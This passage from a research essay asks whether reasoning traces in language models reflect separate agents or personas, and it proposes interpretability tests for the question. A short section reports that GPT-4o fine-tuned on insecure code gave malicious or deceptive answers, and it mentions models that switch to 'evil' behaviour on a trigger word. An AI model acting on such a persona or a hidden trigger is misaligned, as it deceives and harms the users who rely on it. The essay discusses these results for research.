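In the next experiment, Kim and colleagues gave models a style before reinforcement learning began. They had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, write dialogues among two, three or four speakers with different personalities. They kept 600 dialogues that reached the right answer and had the same model write a single-voice solution to each of the same problems. One copy of the base model then learned to imitate 500 of the dialogues, and another learned to imitate the matching monologues. Both copies then went through the same reinforcement learning on Countdown:

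| Model and training step | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

This is stronger evidence than the behaviour counts, because the researchers chose which style each model learned. The dialogues gave the models a faster start in these runs. But Kim and colleagues don't report repeating the runs with different random seeds, so it is hard to know how much the gaps would vary from run to run.

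It is also unclear how long the advantage lasts. According to the main text, the dialogue-trained models reach a higher final accuracy, but according to the caption under the training curves, the two conditions eventually converge. The Qwen model that had no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also caught up with the dialogue-trained one, so it didn't need examples of dialogue to reach the same accuracy. The behaviours may still be useful, because the model developed questions, shifts and conflicts during reinforcement learning.

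For Llama, the researchers joined all the speakers' turns into one block of reasoning so that the dialogues and monologues had comparable lengths. Llama still showed the largest gap in the table, so whatever helped it did not depend on giving each speaker a separate block.

In a further test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues and then used reinforcement learning to train them to classify 23,299 political claims as true, half true or false. These models improved faster than models without the fine-tuning. But the test didn't include models fine-tuned on monologues, so fine-tuning on any written reasoning might have helped as much.

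#### Several voices or practice at correcting errors

The dialogues and monologues cover the same problems and reach the same answers, so Kim and colleagues conclude that "conversational structure itself" drives the improvement. But one of their published examples shows that the two sets also differ in another way.

The task is to find the smallest possible value of $m+n$, where $m$ and $n$ have a greatest common divisor of 8 and a least common multiple of 112. Both solutions reduce this to finding two numbers with a product of 14 and no common factor. The monologue lists the pairs (1, 14) and (2, 7), accepts both and correctly answers 72.

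In the dialogue, the first speaker wrongly rejects (2, 7). The second replies, "We can't discard (2, 7) just yet," and explains why. The first admits the mistake, and they also reach 72. A model that learns from this dialogue, unlike one that learns from the monologue, practises noticing and repairing an error.

The instructions for generating the examples make such differences likely. For the dialogues, the researchers told the model not to be too polite and added that "disagreements can be helpful for the reasoning". For the monologues, they asked only for step-by-step reasoning. The two sets of instructions therefore differed in both the number of voices and the encouragement to disagree.

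The published examples can't show how large this difference is across the whole dataset. Of the three dialogues printed in full, only the one about $m$ and $n$ contains a correction. In another, three speakers take turns stating the next step of a puzzle about swapping balls, and nobody objects. A shorter monologue elsewhere in the paper contains no errors but still ends with a check of its answer. Counting the corrections in all 500 dialogues and 500 monologues would show how far the two sets differ.

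The missing control is a set of monologues in which one voice makes mistakes and corrects them. The example could become: "(2, 7) is out, because the numbers share a factor. Wait, they don't, so both pairs are valid." Ideally, these monologues would match the dialogues in length and contain the same errors and corrections. A set of dialogues without corrections would complete the design:

| | No corrections | Corrections |
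|---|---|---|
| One voice | Kim and colleagues' monologues | Missing |
| Several voices | Missing as a separate set | Kim and colleagues' dialogues, at least in part |

If having several voices helps in itself, models should learn faster from dialogues with corrections than from monologues with the same corrections. If the benefit comes from practice at correcting errors, these dialogues and monologues should work equally well, and both should work better than dialogues in which everyone agrees.

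#### The closest existing control

Gandhi and colleagues came close to running the single-voice condition. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30% accuracy on Countdown after reinforcement learning, compared with about 60% for Qwen-2.5-3B. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write examples of chosen habits, such as backtracking alone or backtracking with verification. When they first trained Llama on examples like these, it matched or exceeded Qwen after the same reinforcement learning.

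Longer text alone did not have this effect. Llama stayed at around 30% to 35% when the examples contained either empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length as the real reasoning.

The examples Gandhi and colleagues describe don't require more than one speaker. Practice at backtracking therefore seems able to produce a large gain in the same model on the same puzzle without any debate, and it could plausibly explain the advantage of dialogue in the later study. But Gandhi and colleagues did not test dialogue, and Claude's examples may have been better than Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct's in other respects, so their results can't show that a second voice adds nothing.

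Another possibility is that the monologues held the models back. Kim and colleagues' monologue-trained Llama levelled off at around 18%, below the 30% that Gandhi and colleagues found for Llama without special preparation. A model that has learned to write one clean solution and stop may rarely make the second attempts that reinforcement learning could reward. Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful habits after they trained it on empty reasoning.

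If this happened to the monologue-trained models, part of the gap in the first table reflects harm from the monologues rather than a benefit of dialogue. The evidence is mixed. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that the monologue-trained models did worse than models trained with reinforcement learning alone, but the paper's caption describes the model without fine-tuning as the slower learner.

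#### Debates that end in wrong answers

James Evans, a co-author of the paper, told VentureBeat that the team had also trained a model on conversations that led to wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, he said, "it performed just as well as reinforcing on the right answer". He took this to mean that the habit of exploring solutions matters most.

The January 2026 preprint and its supplement do not describe this experiment. In them, Kim and colleagues say they selected dialogues with correct solutions. They call one condition in the test on political claims "Conversation → Correct", a label that could be left over from a comparison with incorrect dialogues, but they give no results for such a comparison.

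Gandhi and colleagues published a similar result, in which Llama learned as well from examples with wrong answers as from examples with right ones, as long as the examples showed the same habits. This makes Evans's claim plausible, although the published evidence is about habits such as backtracking, not debates.

Even if his result holds up, it would not show that the model needs several voices. A debate that ends in a wrong answer still contains objections and new attempts, but text in a single voice could contain both too.

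### Whether training creates these behaviours or selects them

In the simplified example of selection, a habit can spread only if the model already shows it occasionally. Gandhi and colleagues argue that the same holds for real reinforcement learning. Before any training on Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B verified, backtracked, set subgoals and reasoned backwards more often than Llama-3.2-3B. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked. The difference between the base models could explain why Qwen improved much more from the same training.

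After Llama had learned all four habits from examples, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced the other two. We would expect this if training keeps whatever helps with the task.

The habits can also come from ordinary text. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pre-training on mathematical web pages filtered for the four habits. With reinforcement learning, this version of Llama then improved about as much as Qwen.

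Venhoff and colleagues argue for selection in the title of another 2025 paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, which Kim and colleagues cite.

#### A signal that the base model does not act on

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origins of backtracking in a model's activations. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

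Ward and colleagues adapted an earlier method from Venhoff and colleagues to find a backtracking direction. They ran 300 of the reasoning model's traces through the base model and used the base model's activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of course, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The resulting direction in the base model's activations tends to precede a change of course in text that the reasoning model wrote.

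Adding this direction to the reasoning model at layer 10 made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The direction worked about as well as one taken from the reasoning model itself, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.74. But neither direction made the base model backtrack.

When Ward and colleagues converted the direction directly into word probabilities, it did not noticeably favour "wait" or "but", so it does not simply make the word "wait" more likely. It may represent something more abstract, such as an unpromising line of reasoning, but the researchers do not identify what.

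On this evidence, backtracking appears to involve both selection and creation. The base model already represented something that precedes a change of course but did not change course in response. Fine-tuning seems to have connected that existing signal to a new response. If so, the "verifier" that writes "Wait" depends at least partly on information the network already had, and fine-tuning did not have to add a separate part to supply it.

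Ward and colleagues tested only one reasoning model and regard the direction as one component of the mechanism. The direction is active across much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Adding random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though the chosen direction had a much stronger effect. The model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, not through reinforcement learning, which might change a network differently.

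#### Recurring internal states

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports a broader reorganisation. It models a reasoning trace as a switching dynamical system, in which a hidden state determines how the activations change from one step to the next. This state can itself change, so a network might follow one pattern for a while and then move to another.

In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the states and the transitions between them were more distinct after reasoning fine-tuning. Swapping the states made the next step harder to predict. Transplanting the reasoning model's dynamics into a base model improved its performance on difficult problems, which suggests the base model had some of the necessary abilities but did not use them on its own.

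The shared-modes reading predicts recurring states of this kind, and the subtler version of the separate-agents reading requires at least these. But the method divides activations into discrete states by design, so finding several is not surprising. How long the states persist and how often the model uses them also changed differently in different models. The results would support separate agents only if a state carried information or aims that the others lacked.

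### Whether the amplified behaviours predict correct answers

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning training amplifies the behaviours that matter most for correct answers. The study used 15,282 responses from 15 language and vision-language models, and compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training. GPT-4o recorded whether each response showed any of nine behaviours.

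For each behaviour $b$, they calculated the *lift*, the difference in accuracy between responses with the behaviour and responses without it:

$$\mathrm{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } b).$$

Reasoning training strongly amplified only three of the behaviours. The table compares them with confidence calibration, which means that the certainty a model expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. The first two columns of figures give the range of frequencies across different tests. The third gives the lift for language models, in percentage points. The last comes from a separate experiment with the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which answered each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, so that the comparison is between attempts at the same problem:

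| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Other models | Lift, all problems | Difference, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Confidence calibration | about the same | about the same | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training does not preferentially amplify the behaviours most closely associated with correct answers. Their calibration result needs care, however, because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled the responses. This may have made it more likely to call the model overconfident when an answer was wrong, and 99.6% of the language-model responses it called well calibrated were right. Calibration is also partly a result of good reasoning, so a model can't simply do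 more of it.

For self-correction, the gap between amplification and success is much smaller than the paper's title suggests. Responses with corrections are more accurate than those without, and the difference more than doubles when comparing attempts at the same problem. Models probably correct themselves more often on hard problems, which lowers the average accuracy of responses with corrections. By contrast, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that responses that changed strategy were less accurate, even on the same problem. But the two studies used different models, and a model can correct one step without changing its strategy.

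Nyandwi and colleagues also measured how often a model reaches the right answer after at least one detected failure in its reasoning. On MATH-500, reasoning models did so in 40.8% of such cases, compared with 17.8% for other models. On LogiQA2, a logic test, reasoning models recovered less often than the others, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. The ability to recover therefore seems to help most on problems that take many steps of calculation.

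The comparison within the same problem is also more relevant to what training amplifies, because PPO rewards an attempt for doing better than expected on that problem. Such a reward would make self-correction more common. It would not directly encourage acknowledging uncertainty if doing so made as little difference during training as it does in the finished model. Acknowledging uncertainty may have become common because it tends to accompany corrections, like the word "Wait" in the simplified example.

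These are correlations in finished models, and the behaviour may have been more useful earlier in training. But if expressions of doubt did spread this way, the wide range of neuroticism scores among the judge's personas could be largely a by-product of training, with little effect on whether the model answers correctly.

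## Tests that would tell separate agents from one computation

To test whether a network contains two agents, researchers need a standard for telling two agents from one. Older work on minds and complex systems offers several.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that some parts of the mind, which he called modules, work with only a limited range of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal even after the viewer has measured them, so the visual system seems to lack access to what the viewer knows. By this standard, a verifier would have to check proposals using different information from the rest of the network. That alone would not make it an agent, since we don't regard a module of the visual system as a second person. Fodor also thought that modules don't weigh a claim against everything a person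 knows, but a verifier does something close to this when it rejects a reaction on general chemical grounds.

Herbert Simon's "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) describes "nearly decomposable" systems, in which interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. In one of his examples, heat passes quickly between the cubicles of a room but slowly through the walls between rooms. Each room soon settles at its own temperature, and for a while we can describe it without mentioning the others. A verifier would be such a part if its passages depended on each other much more than on the ideator's. But an objection has to depend on the proposal it answers, even when two people are talking, so researchers would need to compare the model's reasoning with a dialogue whose speakers are known.

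The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding test in "Real Patterns" (1991). His example was the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid turn on and off by a simple rule. Some shapes, called gliders, travel across the grid, and someone who recognizes a glider can predict where it will be without calculating every square. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows such shortcuts. The verifier would be a real pattern if we could predict a passage better by knowing that it belongs to the verifier than by knowing only that it is a check. A glider has no squares of its own, so a verifier could also be real in this sense while sharing all its machinery with the ideator.

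### Several minds in one conversation

Beckmann and Butlin ask which of a language model's processes would belong to the same mind, if it has one. The leading candidate for such a mind in earlier work is the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of which computers run it. Beckmann and Butlin defend this candidate against older alternatives, but argue that research on personas supports two new ones.

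Beckmann and Butlin's argument starts with an experiment on insecure code. After training on 6,000 examples of it, GPT-4o gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of general questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Examples of code can't have taught the model an evil character's political opinions or choice of dinner guests, so they conclude that the model already had these behaviours and that training moved it along the "evil" persona direction.

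One proposal is that personas occupy distinct regions of activation space. A region counts as a persona if the model tends to end up there, is hard to move out of it, and behaves in character on unrelated subjects. For example, models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and models fine-tuned on extreme sports moved in very similar "evil" directions. Another candidate is "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious character that people tell him they have met in long chatbot conversations.

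On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. A conversation that begins with the assistant persona and drifts to another, Aura, contains two minds, one after the other. On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears. If a user loses their account, starts again and coaxes the same model back to Aura, this is the same Aura on the model-persona view but a new one on the instance-persona view.

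Both views have drawbacks. The railway worker Phineas Gage changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain, yet most people regard him as one person throughout. He also kept his memories, just as a new persona has access to everything the model stored under the old one. On the instance-persona view, therefore, a mind can begin with another mind's memories. On the model-persona view, a single mind has separate conversations that share no memories and may contain contradictory beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the three candidates. The model-persona view also depends on the existence of regions with natural boundaries, which they treat as a hypothesis.

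### Voices that last a sentence

The voices in a reasoning trace are much briefer than Aura, but brevity alone doesn't rule them out as separate agents. Beckmann and Butlin mention fine-tuned models that switch to "evil" behaviour immediately after a trigger word. Their experiment on stored keys and values also suggests how a persona could return after a gap.

The other conditions are harder to meet. A model leaves the assistant's region only under pressure from the conversation, which is part of the evidence that the region exists. In the chemistry trace, the judge assigned 15 separate passages to the verifier, so if the verifier had its own region, the model would have to leave it repeatedly without outside pressure. A persona should also have its own values. The evil persona's values conflict with the assistant's, but the verifier and the associative expert both work towards the same count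 of hydrogen atoms.

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. They cite a study in which a model played historical roles convincingly while its representations of what is true stayed largely intact. By these standards, the verifier is at most a role, and on the instance-persona view the whole trace would involve only one mind.

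Another study cited in the same literature reports that a direction tracking whether a model represents a claim as true can change with the persona, which suggests a direct test. Suppose the expert proposes a reaction, the verifier rejects it, and the expert then returns. If they are separate agents with their own beliefs, the claim that the reaction works might then register as true again. If a single solver has revised its answer, the claim should keep registering as false in both voices.

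### What each reading predicts

The table gives six tests and what we would expect on each reading:

| Test | Separate agents | Shared modes | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads one person's spoken thoughts | One voice, but several in similar model traces | No firm prediction | Several voices in both |
| Rewrite a trace in one voice, keeping the content | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls only if cues for checking disappear | Accuracy stays the same |
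| Record activations at voice boundaries | They jump, and return to the same region with the voice | They change with the activity, whichever voice it is | They change only as much as the words do |
| Block a voice's own earlier passages | More harm than blocking other voices' passages | Harm depends on the content of the passages | Harm doesn't depend on the voice |
| Compare the verifier in chemistry and in writing | Same components | Some overlap, depending on the subject | No more overlap than between any two objections |
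| Impair checking and proposing separately | Effects follow the voice | Effects follow the activity | Effects don't follow the voice |

The first column of predictions assumes that the judge's personas match the agents. If a network contained agents but the judge drew the boundaries between them in the wrong places, most of these tests would miss the agents. Every test therefore needs a positive control, in which the same model writes a dialogue between two characters on request. The experimenter, who knows which character speaks each line, removes the names and applies the test. If the test can't find the two characters in this dialogue, its failure to find agents in a reasoning trace isn't evidence that there are none.

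### Giving the judge a single author

Transcripts that could serve as a single-author control already exist. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, a version of Countdown in which the target is always 24. The published data contain 4,947 usable attempts by 541 people. Participants tried more calculations when they failed to find a solution, so the transcripts of failed attempts should contain many false starts.

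A researcher could give these transcripts to the judge with Kim and colleagues' instructions unchanged. For comparison, the researcher would include a reasoning model's traces on the same puzzles, cut to similar lengths, and two-character dialogues by the same model. If the judge finds one voice in nearly every transcript, two in the dialogues and several in the traces, the personas reflect more than false starts.

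The scripted dialogues would also test the judge's descriptions of expertise, because the experimenter chooses each character's expertise and can compare it directly with the judge's description. In the human debates, the diversity of expertise that the judge inferred correlated at only 0.55 with the diversity in the speakers' biographies.

A simple phrase count should serve as the baseline. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares labels from several judge models with matches to a list of phrases, such as "hold on" for reflection and "another approach" for backtracking, and reports that the methods give consistent results. If the number of such phrases predicts the judge's persona count equally well in human and model texts, the judge is probably responding to the phrases.

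Arithmetic puzzles may not represent other kinds of reasoning. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) includes recordings of 18 people thinking aloud about problems from a more general dataset. Two annotators scored the recordings for 28 elements of reasoning. Eighteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but their transcripts would give a first indication of whether the result holds outside arithmetic.

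### Rewriting a trace in one voice

If separate voices do some of the reasoning, rewriting a trace in a single voice should make the model less accurate, even if the rewrite keeps every step. To test this, the experimenter would stop a trace partway, rewrite it and let the model continue. For example, "Wait, that's not benzene" might become "I'm correcting myself because this is not benzene."

Wang and Peng (2026) produced almost exactly this kind of text in *Aha-Flow Distillation*. They had a language model replace words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Maybe" with statements such as "I'm trying another approach", and told it to keep every result, dead end and correction in the original order.

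Wang and Peng used the rewritten traces to help train other models. Compared with a similar method without those traces, average accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 60.8% to 61.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.5% to 58.6% for Qwen3-4B. The gains are small. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B's gain amounts to about two more correct attempts out of 360. The models received their usual instructions at test time, so the result doesn't show how well they reason in a single voice, but the rewriting method could be used to write traces for a test of that.

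The experimenter would also have to confirm that the trace in one voice and the trace in several have the same content. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) turns each trace into a graph of its calculations and checks that a short and a long rewrite have the same graph. The graph omits wording, so the same check could be used to compare the calculations in the one-voice and several-voice traces.

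#### The closest published attempt

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, came close to running this test. They took traces in which nine reasoning models had solved a problem and had another model paraphrase everything up to a chosen point. The original model then continued eight times.

Accuracy remained high, but paraphrasing lowered it more consistently than any of six other interventions, which included adding false facts and random characters. Expressions of doubt also fell, from 15.3% of sentences in ordinary traces to 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in what the models wrote next.

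The paraphrases changed more than the voice, which weakens this apparent support for the separate-agents reading. In one published example, the original trace includes an open question about whether there is a simpler way to represent a number, followed by "Let me see." The paraphrase replaces the question with a decision that "we can directly use" a single letter for it. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand and report that the meaning was preserved, but this kind of change matters when the test is about doubts and objections.

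The paraphrases also changed how long the models reasoned. Seven of the nine models wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter, while the other two wrote more than three times as much as before. For the seven, a shorter search could explain lower accuracy even if no second voice was lost.

Adding the word "Wait" after an early paraphrase recovered some accuracy. The share of logic problems that the models solved in most of their eight attempts rose by 3 percentage points. A cue to check may therefore be enough to restore part of what the paraphrase removed, which fits the shared-modes reading. But "Wait" also helped after other interventions, especially when the researchers inserted the start of an unrelated trace.

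*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) compared an inserted "Wait," with a neutral "Next,". Judge models labelled more of the continuations after "Wait," as revisions, even in a base model. But "Wait," did not lead a model trained by reinforcement learning to change more of the values in its calculations (a difference of −1.2 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −4.5 to 2.0). The paper calls the test inconclusive because the count of changed values failed a check of whether it measures revision.

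A better experiment would have the same model rewrite each trace twice. Both versions would keep every doubt and correction, but only one would put them in a single voice. If accuracy fell equally with both, the rewriting would be the cause. If it fell further with the single-voice version, the dialogue would matter, though the network could still be one agent that reasons better in dialogue.

### Following a voice through the network

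To test whether a voice has a lasting internal state, a researcher could record the model's activations wherever the judge marks a change of voice. The activations will change somewhat anyway because the words change, so the researcher should compare them with activations at a boundary between two sentences in the same voice. The sentence after each boundary should begin with the same word, such as "But".

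A return to the same state would be more informative than a jump between states. If the verifier has its own state, its third passage should resemble its first more than it resembles a similar check that the judge assigned to another voice. If the state depends only on the activity, all the checks should resemble each other equally. This comparison should use directions from reasoning traces, because Herrmann and colleagues' solver and verifier vectors came from final answers and overlap heavily.

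Even a clear return would not establish a second agent. Beckmann and Butlin's readings during the user's turns suggest that a network can represent another speaker without becoming that speaker.

On the model-persona view, the same mechanisms should produce the verifier in every trace. To test this, an experimenter could find the components that matter most for the verifier's objections in chemistry, disable them during the writing task, and see whether the model still notices added words, as the "semantic fidelity checker" did.

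The comparison should include the components that matter for chemical proposals. The neurons that Han and colleagues found divide largely by subject, so a chemistry objection may share more of them with a chemistry proposal than with an objection about an adjective. If so, the chemistry checker and the adjective checker would share little beyond the judge's descriptions, and it would be hard to call them the same verifier.

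### Blocking a voice's earlier passages

An experimenter can also control which parts of a trace the model can access. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, blocked all attention from later text to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the probabilities of later words changed. They used 20 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaging 144 sentences each.

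To apply this to voices, the experimenter would block the verifier's access to its own earlier passages, then to passages of other voices with the same length and distance. Simon's idea of near-decomposability suggests a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\overline{I}_{\text{same voice}}}{\overline{I}_{\text{different voices}}}.$$

Here $\overline{I}$ is the average change in a later passage when the model can't access an earlier one. If the change is 0.06 for passages of the same voice and 0.04 for passages of different voices, $R$ is 1.5. The experimenter would compare this with $R$ for the two-character dialogues and with the values from shuffled voice labels. If shuffled labels give about the same $R$ as the real ones, the judge's boundaries don't correspond to any boundary in the flow of information.

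In one of Bogdan and colleagues' problems, the model has to find how many binary digits represent the base-16 number 66666. It first reasons that five digits with four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. Blocking access to the 20-bit calculation would probably impair any check of the answer, with or without a separate verifier. A useful test would leave the calculation accessible and block only earlier checks. If a later check then got worse, it relied on something from those checks that the model couldn't easily recover from the calculation.

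Their results suggest that checks are widely accessible within the trace. Sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier steps received the most attention from later text, at least in the 16 attention heads that focus most sharply on particular sentences. But the researchers averaged over all later sentences, so we can't tell whether these sentences received more attention from later checks than from later proposals.

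The blocking method leaves the later words in place, so information they repeat can still reach the model. Its results also agreed only modestly with those of a second method, in which the researchers regenerated the trace many times from a given sentence. The average correlation was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, but two passages in the same voice may be much further apart.

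von Recum and colleagues provide a cruder test of hidden information. After altering a trace at the 30% mark, they let a different model continue it. The new model can't use the old model's keys and values, so it has to build its own from the text, and any information that only the first model could derive is lost. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 94.0% of problems in most attempts when it continued its own traces and 93.8% when it continued those of QwQ-32B. Hidden information from the first model therefore made little difference. But all the models had already solved these problems, so the new model may not have needed the earlier trace at all.

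### Separating checking from proposing

Neuropsychologists learn how the brain divides its work by studying which abilities people lose after brain damage. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes people with global aphasia, who lose nearly all language but can keep many other abilities. This pattern alone could mean that language is more fragile than those abilities. A *double dissociation* also requires the reverse case, in which damage elsewhere impairs another ability and spares language.

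*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats it as an open question whether language models have developed a division like this. Han and colleagues' later results on language and reasoning neurons suggest that they have. Lee and colleagues' findings on attention heads provide at most half of a double dissociation between checking and proposing.

Both halves of a double dissociation have to come from the same network. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), disabling attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat made its version of the Cinderella story fragmented, as in Broca's aphasia. Steering Qwen3.5-9B made its version fluent but irrelevant, as in Wernicke's aphasia. Because these results come from different models, they don't show that either model can lose one ability and keep the other.

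Checking and proposing also need separate scores. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disables one component at a time to see whether a model's comprehension and production are impaired differently, and controls for how severely each intervention disturbs the model's predictions. The paper withdraws one of its statistics because a term shared by both scores explains the result. A test of checking and proposing could easily make the same mistake if it scored them by the accuracy of final answers, which depends on both.

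Even a proper double dissociation would not prove the existence of two agents. In "Double Dissociation Without Modularity" (1995), David Plaut damaged different parts of a small artificial network that had learned to read words. One kind of damage mainly affected abstract words and another mainly affected concrete words, although the network had no separate module for either.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes a different approach, which is to identify something a model's architecture lacks and see whether the model can still do a task. If it can, the task doesn't require the missing part. Reasoning models can produce a dialogue of proposals and objections without a private memory for each voice, so by this reasoning the dialogue doesn't require one. Researchers would still have to intervene on the network to test whether checking and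 proposing use different processes.

#### A worked design

An experimenter could run the test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with 2,000 Countdown puzzles. Countdown suits the test because a program can score every proposal and every check. The experimenter would use half the puzzles to find two sets of attention heads, neurons or directions, one whose removal impairs checking as much as possible and another whose removal does the same to proposing. Both sets would be fixed before the experimenter used the remaining puzzles.

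The checking score would be the share of finished attempts that the model correctly classifies as matching the target or not. The proposing score would be the share of starting points from which at least one of five sampled attempts reaches the target. Each attempt would stop before the model classifies the result, so a faulty check couldn't lower the proposing score.

The model would run intact, then with each set disabled, and finally with random sets that disturb its predictions on ordinary text equally. The components would stay off for the whole continuation, because Lee and colleagues' larger model often corrected its first verdict a moment later. A double dissociation might look like this invented example:

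| Condition | Checking | Proposing |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 50% |
| Checking set disabled | 65% | 48% |
| Proposing set disabled | 88% | 30% |
| Random set disabled | 87% | 47% |

This pattern would show two separable activities, but not two agents. To test for agents, the experimenter would compare checks that the judge assigned to the verifier with checks that it assigned to other voices, matched for position, difficulty and the share of correct attempts.

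Suppose that disabling the checking set lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% on the verifier's checks and from 90% to 70% on the others. The falls differ by 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.09+0.24+0.09+0.21)}{0.10^2} \approx 494$$

checks. The four numbers in the second bracket are $p(1-p)$ for the four accuracies. This calculation treats all the checks as independent, so 500 checks from 500 different traces in each group would be a reasonable minimum. For a baseline, the experimenter would shuffle the voice labels 1,000 times and record how large a difference arises by chance.

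Each reading could fail this test:

- *Separate agents* would fail if the checking set mattered equally for every voice. With 500 checks in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points, so an observed difference of less than 3 points would rule out a true difference of 10.
- *Shared modes* would fail, at least for checking and proposing, if no set impaired one more than the other. This result would carry weight only if the same search could separate two abilities that are known to come apart, such as grammar and arithmetic.
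- *Labels only* would fail if the verifier's checks suffered at least 10 points more than matching checks by other voices, and the difference lay outside the range from the shuffled labels. The judge's personas would then correspond to something in the network. A second judge model should reproduce the result.

The judge might assign nearly all the checks to the verifier, leaving too few for the second group. "Verifier" would then mean little more than "checking", and the experiment could not distinguish an agent from an activity. To avoid this, the experimenter would need a task in which several voices check each other's work, as the judge's personas do in the rewriting trace.
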